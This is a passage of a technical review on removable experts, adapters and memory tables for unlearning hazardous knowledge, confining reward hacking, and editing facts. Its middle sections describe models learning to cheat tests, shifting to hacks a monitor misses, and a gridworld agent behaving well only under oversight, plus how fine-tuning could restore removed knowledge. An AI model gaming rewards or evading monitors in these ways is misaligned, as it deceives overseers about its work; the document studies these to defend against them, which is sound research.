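RMU, the cleanup step, accounts for most of the drop. In Intern-S2, the biology score fell by 53.8 points, of which 4.0 came from the separation training, 15.1 from excision and 34.7 from RMU. Without excision, RMU would have left the score only 3.7 points higher. Excision mattered more in Gemma 4, where RMU alone left the biology score 14.9 points higher than the combination did. On cybersecurity, the difference was at most 4.7 points.

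This also weakens the evidence that the new experts in Qwen3.5 store the hazardous knowledge. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* presents the jump from 32.4% to 80.8% when those experts are put back as direct evidence. Before the cleanup, the model scored 62.9% without them, so it must have kept much of that knowledge elsewhere, and the cleanup changed only layers 7 to 9. The restored experts may partly work by carrying hazardous text past the scrambled experts in those layers, so that later layers can again use the knowledge they still hold. Putting back only the new experts in layers 7 to 9 would show how much of the recovery comes from this bypass.

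### Fine-tuning by the developer and by strangers

The main claim for REX is that the removal lasts through fine-tuning. After fine-tuning on 250 million tokens of instructions and answers, the public REX version of Qwen3.5 scored 42.8% on WMDP-Bio. A version treated only with RMU, using separately chosen settings, rose from 44.1% to 78.3%, close to the original model. Eight other unlearning methods either left the score at 76% or more after fine-tuning or had already ruined the model's general ability. REX held up less well in Intern-S2, where the biology score rose from 29.6% to 55.0%, although with RMU it rose to 82.0%. On cybersecurity, the public versions scored 27.3% for Qwen3.5, 29.8% for Intern-S2 and 34.0% for Gemma 4 after fine-tuning.

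The order of the steps favours REX in this comparison, because RMU was applied before fine-tuning and REX's final deletion of experts came after it. A developer could also fine-tune first and apply RMU just before release, as Li and colleagues point out for companies that keep their weights private. If RMU then worked as well as it did on the original models, it would leave Qwen3.5 at about 44%, level with REX, and Intern-S2 at about 37%, well below REX's 55.0%.

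Someone who downloads the public version can't put the new experts back before fine-tuning it. One of the paper's control experiments approximates this situation by taking the model after excision and cleanup and fine-tuning it without the new experts. The table compares the result with the RMU-only models from the previous table and with the normal REX procedure. All figures are WMDP scores in percent after the same fine-tuning.

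| Model and subject | RMU alone | Fine-tuned without the new experts | Fine-tuned with the new experts, then excised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, biology | 78.8 | 63.0 | 42.8 |
| Intern-S2, biology | 81.0 | 64.6 | 55.0 |
| Gemma 4, biology | 71.5 | 55.7 | 41.3 |
| Qwen3.5, cybersecurity | 43.5 | 35.9 | 27.3 |
| Intern-S2, cybersecurity | 44.7 | 35.9 | 29.8 |
| Gemma 4, cybersecurity | 37.6 | 35.7 | 34.0 |

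Without the new experts, Qwen3.5's biology score rose from 32.4% to 63.0%, almost the same as the 62.9% it scored after excision alone. Intern-S2 also returned to about its excision-only level (64.6% against 64.3%). In these two models, fine-tuning apparently undid the cleanup but not the effect of excision. The other four scores rose less and stayed below their excision-only levels.

Excision makes the removal more durable. After fine-tuning, biology scores were about 16 points lower with excision than with RMU alone in all three models. Cybersecurity scores were lower by 7.6 points for Qwen3.5, 8.8 for Intern-S2 and 1.9 for Gemma 4. Each setting was run only once, so the smallest of these differences could be due to chance.

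The researchers attribute the further benefit of attaching the new experts during fine-tuning to the router, which sends hazardous material to those experts, so that the resulting updates are removed along with them. This resembles absorption in gradient routing. But the fine-tuning data contained no life-science material, so there can have been little biology to absorb. Another possible explanation is that hazardous text can bypass the scrambled experts while the new ones are attached, so training does less to repair them.

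Even the control is milder than what an outsider trying to restore the biology knowledge could do. That person would fine-tune on biology, which none of these runs did. The runs also started from the model before instruction tuning, not from the finished public version, which scored 42.8%. That score is the relevant one for a company that keeps its weights private and does its own fine-tuning. For published weights, the closest available estimate is 63.0%, which probably understates the score that someone trying to restore the knowledge could reach.

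## Confining unwanted behaviour to a removable part

GRAM and REX are designed to remove knowledge from a model. A developer may also want to remove unwanted behaviour, which a model can learn during reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, the model attempts tasks, a program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, which is called reward hacking. For example, a model given the task of writing code to pass a test may rewrite the test instead.

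Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, note that developers have reported reward hacking in several recent frontier models. Learning to reward hack may also affect a model's other behaviour. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding answers that cheated on their tests caused some other misaligned behaviour.

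A common defence is to use a monitor, which is a program or second model that reads each attempt and flags suspected hacks. The developer can then penalise or discard the flagged attempts. But monitors miss some hacks, and those still earn the full reward. Training can therefore replace the hacks that the monitor catches with hacks that it misses.

A developer can also use the monitor for gradient routing. In a procedure that Cloud and colleagues call "expand, route, ablate", the developer adds new parameters to the model, directs updates from the attempts the monitor flags to these parameters, and deletes them after training. The monitor then affects where the model learns a behaviour but not the reward for that behaviour.

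### A gridworld with partial labels

Cloud and colleagues first tried this on a small agent that moves around a five-by-five grid containing a diamond and a ghost. The agent should go to the diamond. An episode ends when the agent reaches the diamond or the ghost, or after 32 steps. At the start of each episode, the diamond's square and the ghost's square are each under oversight with probability p. The training program can detect which of the two the agent reached only if that square was under oversight. The agent can see which squares are under oversight, so it could learn to behave well only when watched.

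The agent's network was itself a tiny MoE model, with one expert for each square and a gate Γ between 0 and 1:

output = Γ · E(diamond) + (1 − Γ) · E(ghost)

The agent earned a reward of 1 for reaching either square. When the program had data on which square the agent had reached, it updated only the matching expert and trained the gate to favour that expert. In all other episodes it updated both experts as usual. After training, Cloud and colleagues set Γ to 1, which switched off the ghost expert.

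With 5% oversight, this agent did about as well as agents trained by the other methods with 30% oversight. One of those methods gave a reward of −1 when the agent was seen visiting the ghost. Its agent learned to avoid the ghost under oversight, but without oversight it went there whenever the ghost was nearer than the diamond. Another method discarded episodes in which the program could not identify the square the agent had reached. It kept every episode in which the agent reached no square but only some of the others, so its data were unrepresentative. When oversight was below 40%, this method failed to learn the best behaviour, however long training lasted.

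Without its ghost expert, the agent still walked onto a ghost that lay on the shortest path to the diamond. Deleting the expert had removed the agent's tendency to seek ghosts, but the remaining expert had never learned to avoid them.

### How GRAFT trains its adapters

Ward and colleagues adapted the procedure to language models in October 2026 and called it GRAFT (gradient routing adapter fine-tuning). They freeze a finished dense model and add two small feed-forward networks, or adapters, to every layer:

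output = FF(x) + kept(x) + removable(x)

The adapters are small. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the two together add about 0.7% to the parameter count. The monitor's verdict determines which adapter learns:

| Attempt | Adapters that run | Adapters that learn |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | Both | Removable only, with a doubled gradient |
| Not flagged | Both | Both |
| On an "anchor" task | Kept only | Kept only |

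The doubling makes up for the kept adapter's missing update. Without the doubling, the model would learn flagged hacks more slowly than unflagged ones, so the monitor would act as a mild penalty. Anchor tasks train the model in the form the developer will release. Ideally, they resemble the main task but offer no way to cheat.

In this kind of reinforcement learning, the model makes several attempts at each problem, and training favours those whose reward is above the group's average. Suppose a flagged hack and an honest solution each receive a reward of 1, and two failures receive 0. The average is 0.5, so the three unflagged attempts score +0.5, −0.5 and −0.5 relative to it. These scores add up to −0.5, so the kept adapter would mostly learn what to avoid. GRAFT instead compares attempts with the average of the unflagged ones, which is 1/3 here. The three scores become +0.67, −0.33 and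 −0.33, which add up to zero.

### Cheating at a number game

The largest reinforcement-learning experiment used Qwen3-8B and a game called Countdown, in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target, such as 44 + 19 + 35 = 98. The model returned a solution and the code that tests it, and earned the reward if the solution passed the test. It could cheat by replacing the test with one that always passes, by removing the rule that each number must be used once, or by substituting an easier problem. The monitor caught every case of the first cheat and no cases of the other two.

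Before reinforcement learning, the model cheated in 4.7% of attempts, partly because Ward and colleagues had fine-tuned it to cheat more consistently. With ordinary training, it cheated in most attempts by replacing the test. Penalising flagged attempts stopped that cheat, but the model then removed the number rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer who saw only the reward and the monitor's flags might have thought this model was not cheating.

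With GRAFT, the model replaced the test in up to 38% of attempts while both adapters were on. With the removable adapter deleted, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, counting all three methods. On a version of the game that allowed no cheating, its solve rate was about 16 percentage points higher than before training, on a par with the best alternatives. The routing was essential, because when Ward and colleagues trained both adapters on every attempt and then deleted one, the model still cheated about 22% of the time.

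GRAFT's advantage depended on the game. When cheating worked on only half of the problems, inoculation prompting did as well as GRAFT. Inoculation prompting tells the model to cheat during training, so that cheating is less likely to become a habit, and drops the instruction afterwards.

### Six toy tasks and a coding agent

Ward and colleagues also trained SmolLM2, a model with 135 million parameters, on six simple tasks. In one, it answered questions such as what colour a banana is, and earned extra reward for adding "indeed", "actually", "exactly" or "quite". The monitor missed "indeed", so when flagged answers were penalised, the model learned to use that word consistently. Across the six tasks, models trained by penalising or discarding flagged answers hacked almost exclusively in ways the monitor missed. GRAFT led to less hacking than any other method, and the model still improved on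 the intended tasks, though often less than with penalties.

The monitor did influence the reward slightly in these six tasks. They had no separate anchor task, so in a fifth of the attempts the kept adapter practised alone on the same task, with a penalty for flagged answers. Without this practice, performance on the intended task fell almost to zero in two of the six tasks. In Countdown, leaving out the anchor task made no significant difference.

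Ward and colleagues trained the largest model, Qwen3-32B, on a fixed set of other models' recorded attempts at coding tasks. Half of the recordings contained reward hacking, and the researchers labelled a random fifth of that half. They then tested the model on 99 new tasks, with and without a prompt to look for ways to cheat. With the prompt, the GRAFT model never cheated, while the untrained model and a model trained only on honest recordings each cheated on about 30% of tasks. The GRAFT model solved about as many tasks honestly as the model trained only on honest recordings.

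Zero out of 99 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%, and Ward and colleagues trained only one model per method. Without the prompt, most methods produced little cheating, so the test showed little difference between them. The labels were missing at random, so the experiment did not test labelling that systematically misses certain cases. Ward and colleagues add that a model that won't cheat even when told to is failing to follow instructions, which a developer may not want.

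### Why unflagged hacks might follow flagged ones

Unflagged hacks update both adapters, so the kept adapter could in principle learn them. Ward and colleagues suggest three reasons it may learn little of them.

**The model may explore less.** Once it earns the full reward by replacing the test, it has little to gain from other cheats, so they stay rare and the kept adapter is trained on few examples of them. This fits the Countdown results. It can't explain the coding results, where the training data were fixed, or the toy tasks in which the model kept producing unflagged hacks throughout training.

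Inoculation uses a removable adapter that already makes a hack likely, so another example of the hack changes the model less. In a simple choice between hacking and not hacking, the gradient from a rewarded hack is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the hack's current probability. This gradient is nine times as large at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9.

**Absorption.** The removable adapter may already have neurons that respond to opportunities for cheating. Both adapters add their outputs at the same point in the layer, so they receive the same error signal. The gradient for a neuron's output weights is that signal times the neuron's activation, so a neuron with an activation of 3 gets three times the gradient of one with an activation of 1. The adapter whose neurons already respond to these opportunities therefore learns more of the cheating.

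The evidence for the last two is limited. In informal tests on toy tasks, Ward and colleagues did not find clearly different gradients in the two adapters. They did find that GRAFT beat a method that relies on inoculation alone. Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) developed that method in *Inoculation Adapters*. It first trains an adapter on the unwanted behaviour, freezes it while a second adapter learns the task, and then discards the first. Across nine experiments, stronger suppression of the unwanted trait generally came with weaker learning of the wanted one. Some variants also left hidden triggers that brought the unwanted trait back.

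Less exploration requires only that other hacks offer little reward beyond what the flagged ones earn. But inoculation and absorption should not work if the missed hacks have little in common with the flagged ones. In a toy task on addition, GRAFT succeeded when the monitor caught "indeed" and missed the other three words. When Ward and colleagues had the monitor catch those three words and miss "indeed", the model hacked about 60% of the time after deletion. They suggest that a monitor has to catch a substantial share of hacks. But this second monitor would have caught at least 19% of the hacks the model produced before training, and GRAFT succeeded in the banana task with a monitor that caught 20%. The share of hacks a monitor would catch before training apparently doesn't determine whether GRAFT will work.

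Tests on new coding problems also gave mixed results. With both adapters on, the model trained on Countdown wrote the expected answers directly into its code, a cheat it had not seen in training. On one set of problems, its overall cheating rate was 39.6%, up from 11.5% before reinforcement learning, and deleting the removable adapter lowered it to 9.9%. But in four of five versions whose instructions differed more, the removable adapter had almost no effect on cheating, and deleting it reduced task performance by 3 to 7 points.

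GRAFT can also fail because hacking prevents the model from learning the intended skill. In one version of a sorting task, the model copied the unsorted list on every problem. It produced no correctly sorted lists for training to reward, so neither adapter learned to sort. Penalties worked slightly better because they made sorting worthwhile on more problems.

All the reinforcement-learning monitors followed simple rules, and Ward and colleagues chose tasks on which penalties were known to fail. A language-model monitor would have less predictable blind spots. *Can steering vectors drive gradient routing?*, a small study of Qwen3-4B, did without a monitor and instead used pairs of honest and cheating solutions to set the starting weights of two adapters. Deleting the adapter primed for cheating reduced the cheating rate from 0.529 to 0.195. However, the rate was still 0.22 when the priming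 was reversed, and each test used only 32 problems, so the priming may have contributed little.

### From adapters to experts

GRAFT adds adapters to a frozen model, so deleting them removes only behaviour learned during the new training. Any tendency to cheat that the original model had remains in its weights.

No published work seems to confine unwanted behaviour to removable experts in an MoE language model. The gridworld agent had two experts but was not a language model. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* moves hazardous knowledge into removable experts but does not apply the method to behaviour.

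In an MoE version, if the router didn't send an unflagged hack to the removable expert, that expert could not absorb any of the learning, and the other experts would learn the hack. DEMix failed with incomplete labels for this reason. A developer could avoid this by running the removable expert on every token during training, like a shared expert, but that expert would then work much like one of GRAFT's adapters.

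Cloud and colleagues expect tendencies to be easier to separate than capabilities. For example, defending a computer system and attacking one require many of the same skills, but a tendency to attack might be confined to one module. Deleting that module may leave the remaining parts to handle situations it used to handle, and further training to repair the damage could bring the tendency back.

### Putting a safeguard in one module

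Researchers have also tried the reverse, which is to put good behaviour in a separate module. The safety experts that Sun and colleagues added to dense models are one example. Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, did this at Apple with small networks that read the main model's internal vectors but leave its weights unchanged. The next word depends on a mixture of two sets of scores:

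scores = λ · z(model) + (1 − λ) · z(safety module)

A second small network classifies each request as safe or unsafe. If the request is classified as safe, λ is 1 and the main model answers alone. Otherwise, a lower λ activates the safety module. The table compares ordinary safety fine-tuning with two versions of this method, both of which set λ to 0 on unsafe requests. The main model, Zephyr-7B, had no explicit safety training.

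| Model | Safe replies on JailbreakBench (%) | Harm score on StrongREJECT (lower is better) | MMLU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B alone | 15 | 0.58 | 51.2 |
| Ordinary safety fine-tuning | 66 | 0.04 | 46.0 |
| Module made from copies of the last two layers | 55 | 0.11 | 50.2 |
| Small network beside the whole model | 74 | 0.04 | 48.7 |

Deleting the module would return the model to the first row. For the small network, the share of safe replies would fall from 74% to 15%, while the MMLU score would rise by 2.5 points. A developer can measure this loss exactly by running the model with the module off, but cannot do so when safety training has changed the shared weights.

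*SafeRI* (2026) uses a similar separation in a model that handles images and text. Before each token, a detector decides whether to switch on a safety adapter. While the adapter is off, the model's predictions are exactly those of the frozen original. The adapter can stay off when the original model already refuses a request, so deleting the adapter should leave those refusals intact. Logging when the adapter switches on would let an auditor see when the added safeguard acted, but not how the original model produces its own refusals.

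Krishna and colleagues wanted a safeguard that took little compute to run and was easy to update, and did not set out to make it easier to inspect. Their module also depends on the main model's internal vectors, so reading the module's weights alone would not fully explain how it recognises a harmful request. A developer who wanted to keep the whole safeguard in the module would need a main model with no safety training, and deleting the module would then leave that model with no safeguard.

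## Storing knowledge in a trained lookup table

A removable expert or adapter holds a whole subject or behaviour. A trained memory divides its contents much more finely, into millions of rows, and the model reads at most a few hundred of them for each token. If each fact sat in a few identifiable rows, a developer could correct it by changing only those rows. How close a model comes to this depends partly on how it selects rows. Some memories compare the token's current vector with trained keys, while others compute row numbers directly from the text.

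### Selecting rows with product keys

Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues (2019), in *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys*, replaced a feed-forward layer with a memory of the first kind. The layer turns the token's vector into a query q, scores the key of every row against q, and keeps the k best rows. Its output is

w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_k v_k

where each v is the vector stored in a chosen row and the weights w come from applying softmax to the scores. This resembles the key-value reading of an ordinary feed-forward layer, except that all but k of the values drop out.

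Scoring a million keys for every token would take too long. Product keys avoid this by storing two sets of 1,024 half-keys. Each half-key in the first set pairs with each one in the second, which gives 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576 rows. The layer splits the query into halves q₁ and q₂, and the score of the row that combines half-keys cᵢ and c′ⱼ is

score(i, j) = q₁ · cᵢ + q₂ · c′ⱼ

Suppose k is 2, the best two scores in the first set are 5 and 4, and the best two in the second are 3 and 1. The layer adds up only the four combinations, which come to 8, 7, 6 and 5, and keeps the rows that score 8 and 7. No other row can be in the top two, because replacing a lower-scoring half-key with either of the best two in its set would produce a higher-scoring row. With k = 32, the layer scores 2,048 half-keys and adds up 1,024 combinations, instead of scoring more than a million full keys.

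The memory in their main experiments ran four such searches per token, each with its own query and half-keys, and so read up to 128 rows. A 12-layer model with one memory layer had a perplexity of 15.6, slightly better than the 16.0 of a 24-layer model without one, and ran about twice as fast.

Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, scaled the design up to 128 billion memory parameters. Three layers of their model read from the same table. The scores below are for models built on a 1.3-billion-parameter dense model.

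| Model | Total parameters | NaturalQuestions (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | PIQA (everyday physics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 1.3 billion | 7.8 | 32.6 | 72.7 |
| MoE | 3.5 billion | 8.1 | 31.5 | 73.7 |
| Memory, 1 million rows | 3.4 billion | 13.7 | 42.9 | 75.4 |
| Memory, 64 million rows | 138.7 billion | 20.8 | 62.1 | 77.3 |

The memory helped most on factual questions. The comparison with MoE is weaker than it looks, because the MoE model had only four large experts per layer and assigned tokens to them differently in training than in testing. A table also can't fully replace the feed-forward layers. In a smaller model, replacing three of them gave the lowest loss, and replacing six was no better than replacing one.

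### Selecting rows by hashing the text

Engram, the memory that Cheng and colleagues developed, does without the search. It takes the last two tokens and the last three tokens of the text so far. (A sequence of n tokens is an n-gram.) It first merges variants of a token that differ only in details such as capital letters, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. Then a hash function φ, a fixed formula that scrambles its input into a number, turns each n-gram into a row number:

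row(n, k) = φₙ,ₖ(last n tokens)

Each n-gram length has eight hash functions, each with its own table, so k runs from 1 to 8 here. Each Engram layer therefore reads 16 rows per token and concatenates them into one vector e.

The rows depend only on the last few tokens, so they may not suit the wider context. A gate α between 0 and 1 sets how much of them the model uses:

α = σ(norm(h) · norm(W_K e) / √d)

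v = α · W_V e

In these formulas, h is the token's current vector, d is the number of entries in h, and W_K and W_V are trained matrices. The function norm rescales a vector to a standard size, and σ keeps α between 0 and 1. A short filter then mixes v with the values from three, six and nine tokens earlier, and the layer adds the result to the residual stream.

The gate is sensitive to small changes in the angle between the two vectors. If we ignore some trained scaling factors, the expression inside σ is √d times the cosine of that angle. In Engram's 27-billion-parameter model, √d is about 51, so a cosine of 0.05 gives a gate of 0.93 and a cosine of −0.05 gives 0.07. At a cosine of zero the gate is 0.5, so the model suppresses a retrieved memory only when the cosine is negative.

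### What moves into the table

To test the design, Cheng and colleagues trained two models on the same 262 billion tokens. Each has 26.7 billion parameters and uses 3.8 billion of them per token. One is an ordinary MoE model with 72 routed experts per layer. The other has 55, with the saved parameters put into a 5.7-billion-parameter lookup table.

| Test | MoE | Engram | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
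| PopQA (facts, many of them obscure) | 19.2 | 19.4 | +0.2 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 48.8 | 50.7 | +1.9 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 28.3 | 30.7 | +2.4 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 57.4 | 60.4 | +3.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 70.1 | 73.8 | +3.7 |
| BBH (varied reasoning problems) | 50.9 | 55.9 | +5.0 |

The paper's abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but that is the gain on MMLU-Redux, a revised version of the test. Scores rose most on reasoning and least on the two tests of factual recall, where the gains should have been largest if the table were simply a store of facts.

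Cheng and colleagues attribute this to the work the table saves the model. An ordinary model takes about six layers to combine the words "Diana, Princess of Wales" into a representation of one person. A table can supply that combination almost at once, which leaves more layers for reasoning. Consistent with this explanation, the vectors at layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those at about layer 12 of the MoE model.

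They also varied the share of spare parameters (those a given token does not use) in the table. The loss was lowest with 20–25% in the table and the rest in experts. With about 60% in the table, the model did no better than an ordinary MoE model, so a lookup can replace only some of the computation.

The size of the benefit is uncertain. Cheng, Guan and colleagues (2026) trained their own Engram models at a smaller scale in *Memory Grafting*. At 2.8 billion parameters, Engram averaged 52.4 over nine tests and MoE averaged 52.0. At 0.9 billion, Engram averaged 45.0 and MoE 45.6, but Engram would have been ahead by about half a point without a single test of yes-or-no questions.

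### Switching the table off

Cheng and colleagues also ran the 27-billion-parameter model with the table's output set to zero. Its scores on factual tests fell to 29–44% of their former level, with TriviaQA lowest. Scores on reading comprehension tests, where the answer is in the passage, stayed at 81–93% of their former level. Cheng and colleagues conclude that the table is the main store of the model's factual knowledge.

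Two things weaken that conclusion. The model never trained without its table, so some of the loss may come from the disruption of removing it, as Cheng and colleagues acknowledge. Their account of the reasoning gains also suggests that, if the table identifies Diana, later layers may still store the facts about her but fail to retrieve them without that identification.

Results from newer models are more mixed. DeepSeek-V4 left Engram out, but its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, has Engram layers in blocks 2 and 15, according to *Let the Gate Decide* (2026). Two other released models, LongCat-Flash-Lite and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, also have n-gram tables. In *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits*, Han, Jung and colleagues (2026) removed the tables from all three models. Each cell gives the score with the n-gram table and then without it.

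| Test | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | LongCat-Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | 44.2 → 20.9 | 36.3 → 26.6 | 26.6 → 11.8 |
| TriviaQA | 87.9 → 75.0 | 82.3 → 73.4 | 68.5 → 31.2 |
| MMLU | 88.2 → 82.2 | 86.8 → 85.9 | 80.8 → 28.5 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 96.4 → 95.8 | 87.6 → 83.0 | 90.8 → 13.0 |
| HumanEval (programming) | 97.6 → 90.2 | 95.7 → 94.5 | 68.9 → 9.1 |

LongCat lost nearly everything, probably because it has no gate and averages the table's rows into each token's input vector. Removing the rows therefore distorts the input to every later layer.

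Without its lookup table, DeepSeek's model kept 85% of its TriviaQA score, compared with 29% for the earlier Engram model, so it must store most of what it needs for that test elsewhere. The table mattered more for obscure facts. Han and colleagues sorted the PopQA questions into five groups by the popularity of their subjects. Accuracy fell from 68% to 52% in the most popular group and from 34% to 13% in the least popular. Access to the table would therefore be most useful for the obscure facts that deletion requests are likely to concern.

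### Updating only the rows that a fact uses

A developer who wants to teach a model a new fact can fine-tune only the table, but this still causes forgetting if the training changes rows that many other texts use. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, therefore gave each row a score, which they borrowed from document search:

score(i) = [c(i) / total reads] · log[(B + 1) / (b(i) + 1)]

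Here c(i) is the number of times the model reads row i while processing a batch of text about the new fact. B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary web text (1,000 in this case), and b(i) is the number of those batches in which the model reads row i at least once.

Suppose row 1 accounts for 2% of the reads in the new batch and appears in 900 of the 1,000 ordinary batches. Its score is 0.02 × log(1,001/901), or about 0.002. Row 2 accounts for 0.5% of the reads but appears in only nine ordinary batches, so its score is 0.005 × log(1,001/10), or about 0.023. Row 2 scores about 11 times as high because it is much more specific to the new fact.

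Training then changes only the highest-scoring rows. The other rows that the model reads still contribute to its predictions, but the method blocks their gradients, much as gradient routing does.

Lin and colleagues used a 1.3-billion-parameter model in which a product-key memory of about a million rows replaced one feed-forward layer. They taught it 1,000 facts from TriviaQA one after another. Each training batch contained paraphrases of a single fact and changed at most 500 rows. They measured forgetting by testing the model on questions from NaturalQuestions.

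| Method | Fall in NaturalQuestions score |
|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 89% |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 71% |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 11% |

The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others. But full fine-tuning and LoRA started from a dense model without a memory, so the table compares different models as well as different methods. The three methods also used different optimisers (the rules that turn gradients into updates). Lin and colleagues also tried full fine-tuning and LoRA with the optimiser that suited the sparse method, and both forgot less but also learned less.

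Comparisons within the memory model have fewer confounding factors. When every row that the model read was trained, it learned a similar amount but forgot more. Training the whole model caused much worse forgetting. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already trained models and again reports little forgetting.

Lin and colleagues also counted the rows that the model read both for every paraphrase of a fact and for the question about it. There were typically 100 to 500, but not all of them had to change. For a question about how long the swimmer Michelle Smith-de Bruin was banned, there were 477 such rows, and training 25 was enough for the model to answer correctly.

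A fact is therefore spread unevenly over multiple rows of the table. The experiment tested only whether the model could learn facts, not whether changing the same rows would make it forget a fact it already knew.

### What happens when someone edits an Engram row

Product keys help with paraphrases because the query comes from the token's vector, which partly reflects meaning. Engram's row numbers depend instead on the exact words. Its formulas lead to two problems.

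An edit to the table may change a fact in one wording but not in another. Suppose the fact is that Microsoft owns Bing Videos, and each word is one token. In "The owner of Bing Videos is", the model reads the rows for "Bing Videos" and "of Bing Videos" when it reaches the end of the name. In "Everyone knows that Bing Videos belongs to", it reads the rows for "Bing Videos" and "that Bing Videos". An edit to the rows for "of Bing Videos" therefore has no effect on the second sentence. An edit to the rows for "Bing Videos" affects both, but it also affects sentences about when the service began or how it works.

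Edits are harder to target when names are longer. At the end of "Diana, Princess of Wales", the model reads the rows for "of Wales" and "Princess of Wales". It reads the same rows for "Catherine, Princess of Wales", so an edit about one woman can alter answers about the other unless the gate or later layers separate them. When a text calls Diana only by her first name, the model reads neither set of rows.

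The second problem is collision, in which a hash function sends unrelated phrases to the same row. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash has 768 million rows and reads 48 per token, one for each hash function, so each function has about 16 million rows. A vocabulary the size of the one in Cheng and colleagues' experiments allows nearly 10 billion two-token phrases, or roughly 600 for each of those 16 million rows. Most never occur in real text, but many rows must still serve several phrases that do.

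Using several hash functions limits how much an edit to one phrase affects others. Two phrases that share a row under one function will almost never share one under another. With eight functions, editing all the rows for a two-token phrase would usually change only an eighth of what the model reads for a colliding two-token phrase. The gate may reduce the effect further.

Researchers disagree about the effect of collisions. *TF-Engram* (2026) argues that collisions make the rows ambiguous and weaken the memory. *A Collision-Free Hot-Tier Extension for Engram-Style Conditional Memory* (2026) suggests that they may help by making similar phrases share a row, but this is hard to reconcile with the fact that hash functions ignore meaning. *Scaling Embeddings Outperforms Scaling Experts in Language Models* (2026), which describes LongCat's table, reports that collisions become unusually common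 when the number of rows is close to a multiple of the vocabulary size.

### A test of editing by phrase

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, tested the wording problem on LongCat-Flash-Lite. Their method has three steps. First, the model itself writes other wordings of the fact, mainly varying the words just before the subject's name. Next, the method finds one change δ to the memory's output at the end of the name that makes the model give the new answer across all the wordings. ROME does something similar for a feed-forward layer. Finally, the method divides δ among the phrases by finding the updates u that minimise

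Σ(wordings) ‖Σ(phrases in the wording) u − δ‖² + Σ(phrases) λ ‖u‖²

The first term makes the updates for each wording add up to nearly δ. The second discourages large updates, and its constant λ is higher for phrases that are short or common, because more unrelated texts contain them. Suppose λ is 0.3 for "Bing Videos" and 0.1 for "of Bing Videos", and there is only one wording. The best solution gives the shorter phrase 0.23δ and the longer one 0.70δ, which add up to 0.93δ.

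When two facts share a phrase, the method calculates a single update for the phrase, balancing the wordings of both facts. Solving for each wording separately cut efficacy on the ZsRE questions from 97.3 to 57.4.

The next table gives results after 2,000 CounterFact edits, with the same three scores as in the experiments on expert matrices.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalisation | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
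| Before editing | 9.5 | 11.2 | 86.8 |
| MoEEdit (changes the experts) | 99.1 | 67.1 | 63.5 |
| Fine-tuning the phrases in the original prompt | 99.0 | 59.1 | 85.2 |
| EngramEdit | 99.5 | 97.0 | 85.2 |

In the third row, fine-tuning only the phrases at the end of the name in the original prompt worked almost perfectly on that prompt but failed on about two-fifths of the paraphrases, which confirms the wording problem. With EngramEdit, half of the remaining failures came from the roughly 2% of paraphrases that contained none of the edited phrases.

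The model could also reason with the new facts, to a limited extent. On questions that combine several facts, EngramEdit was about as accurate as ordinary fine-tuning when the model had to answer immediately, but nearly three times as accurate as the best alternative when the model could write out its reasoning. The written steps name the intermediate people and things, so the edited phrases appear in the text.

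After 5,000 edits, the model kept more than 96% of its average score on six general tasks. Its score fell most on the task of judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. The two sentences can contain different phrases, so an edit may change how the model reads only one of them.

The experiment leaves the collision problem open. Cai and colleagues left the original table unchanged and kept their updates in a separate store that matches exact phrases, so an update for "of Bing Videos" could not affect another phrase that shares its row. Writing the same updates into the hashed rows would remove that protection, and no published experiment seems to have measured the damage. LongCat also has no gate, whereas in Engram changing a row changes the gate, because the gate depends on what the model retrieves. Cai and colleagues derive a version of their method for gated memories but do not test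 it.

### Why removal is harder than correction

EngramEdit overrides the old fact without erasing it. When Cai and colleagues switched off the updates for a fact, the model's output on average favoured the original answer again. Switching off the same number of unrelated updates made no difference. A company hosting the model can therefore withdraw one faulty correction without disturbing the rest, but anyone with the weights can also remove the corrections.

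A more thorough approach would set the relevant rows to zero. No one seems to have published a test of this on single facts, but it might have little effect, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash still answered most TriviaQA questions with every row removed. Its experts and attention components evidently hold, or can reconstruct, much of the same knowledge.

The developer would also have to find every phrase that leads to the fact, including nicknames, misspellings and names in other languages. Zeroing the rows for each phrase would remove everything else those rows contribute, including their share of the memory for any colliding phrases.

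### What an auditor can check

An auditor can log every row that a model reads, and with Engram can do so without running the model. The auditor can compare the table before and after an edit, list the rows that changed, and search any collection of texts for phrases that would make the model read those rows.

If the model looks up none of the changed rows while processing a text, its computation is exactly the same as before, provided nothing else in the model has changed. The auditor can leave such texts out of the tests for side effects, which is rarely possible after a change to an expert or a LoRA adapter. In Cai and colleagues' experiment, more than 92% of the new errors on unrelated questions involved edited phrases. In principle the figure should be 100%, so their count may not have covered every position in the text.

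With product keys, the auditor has to run the model to find out which rows it reads. Lin and colleagues' model reads the same rows for a given text after an edit, because everything that determines the selection is frozen. In a model with several memory layers, editing one layer can change the queries in later ones, much as editing an expert can change later routing.

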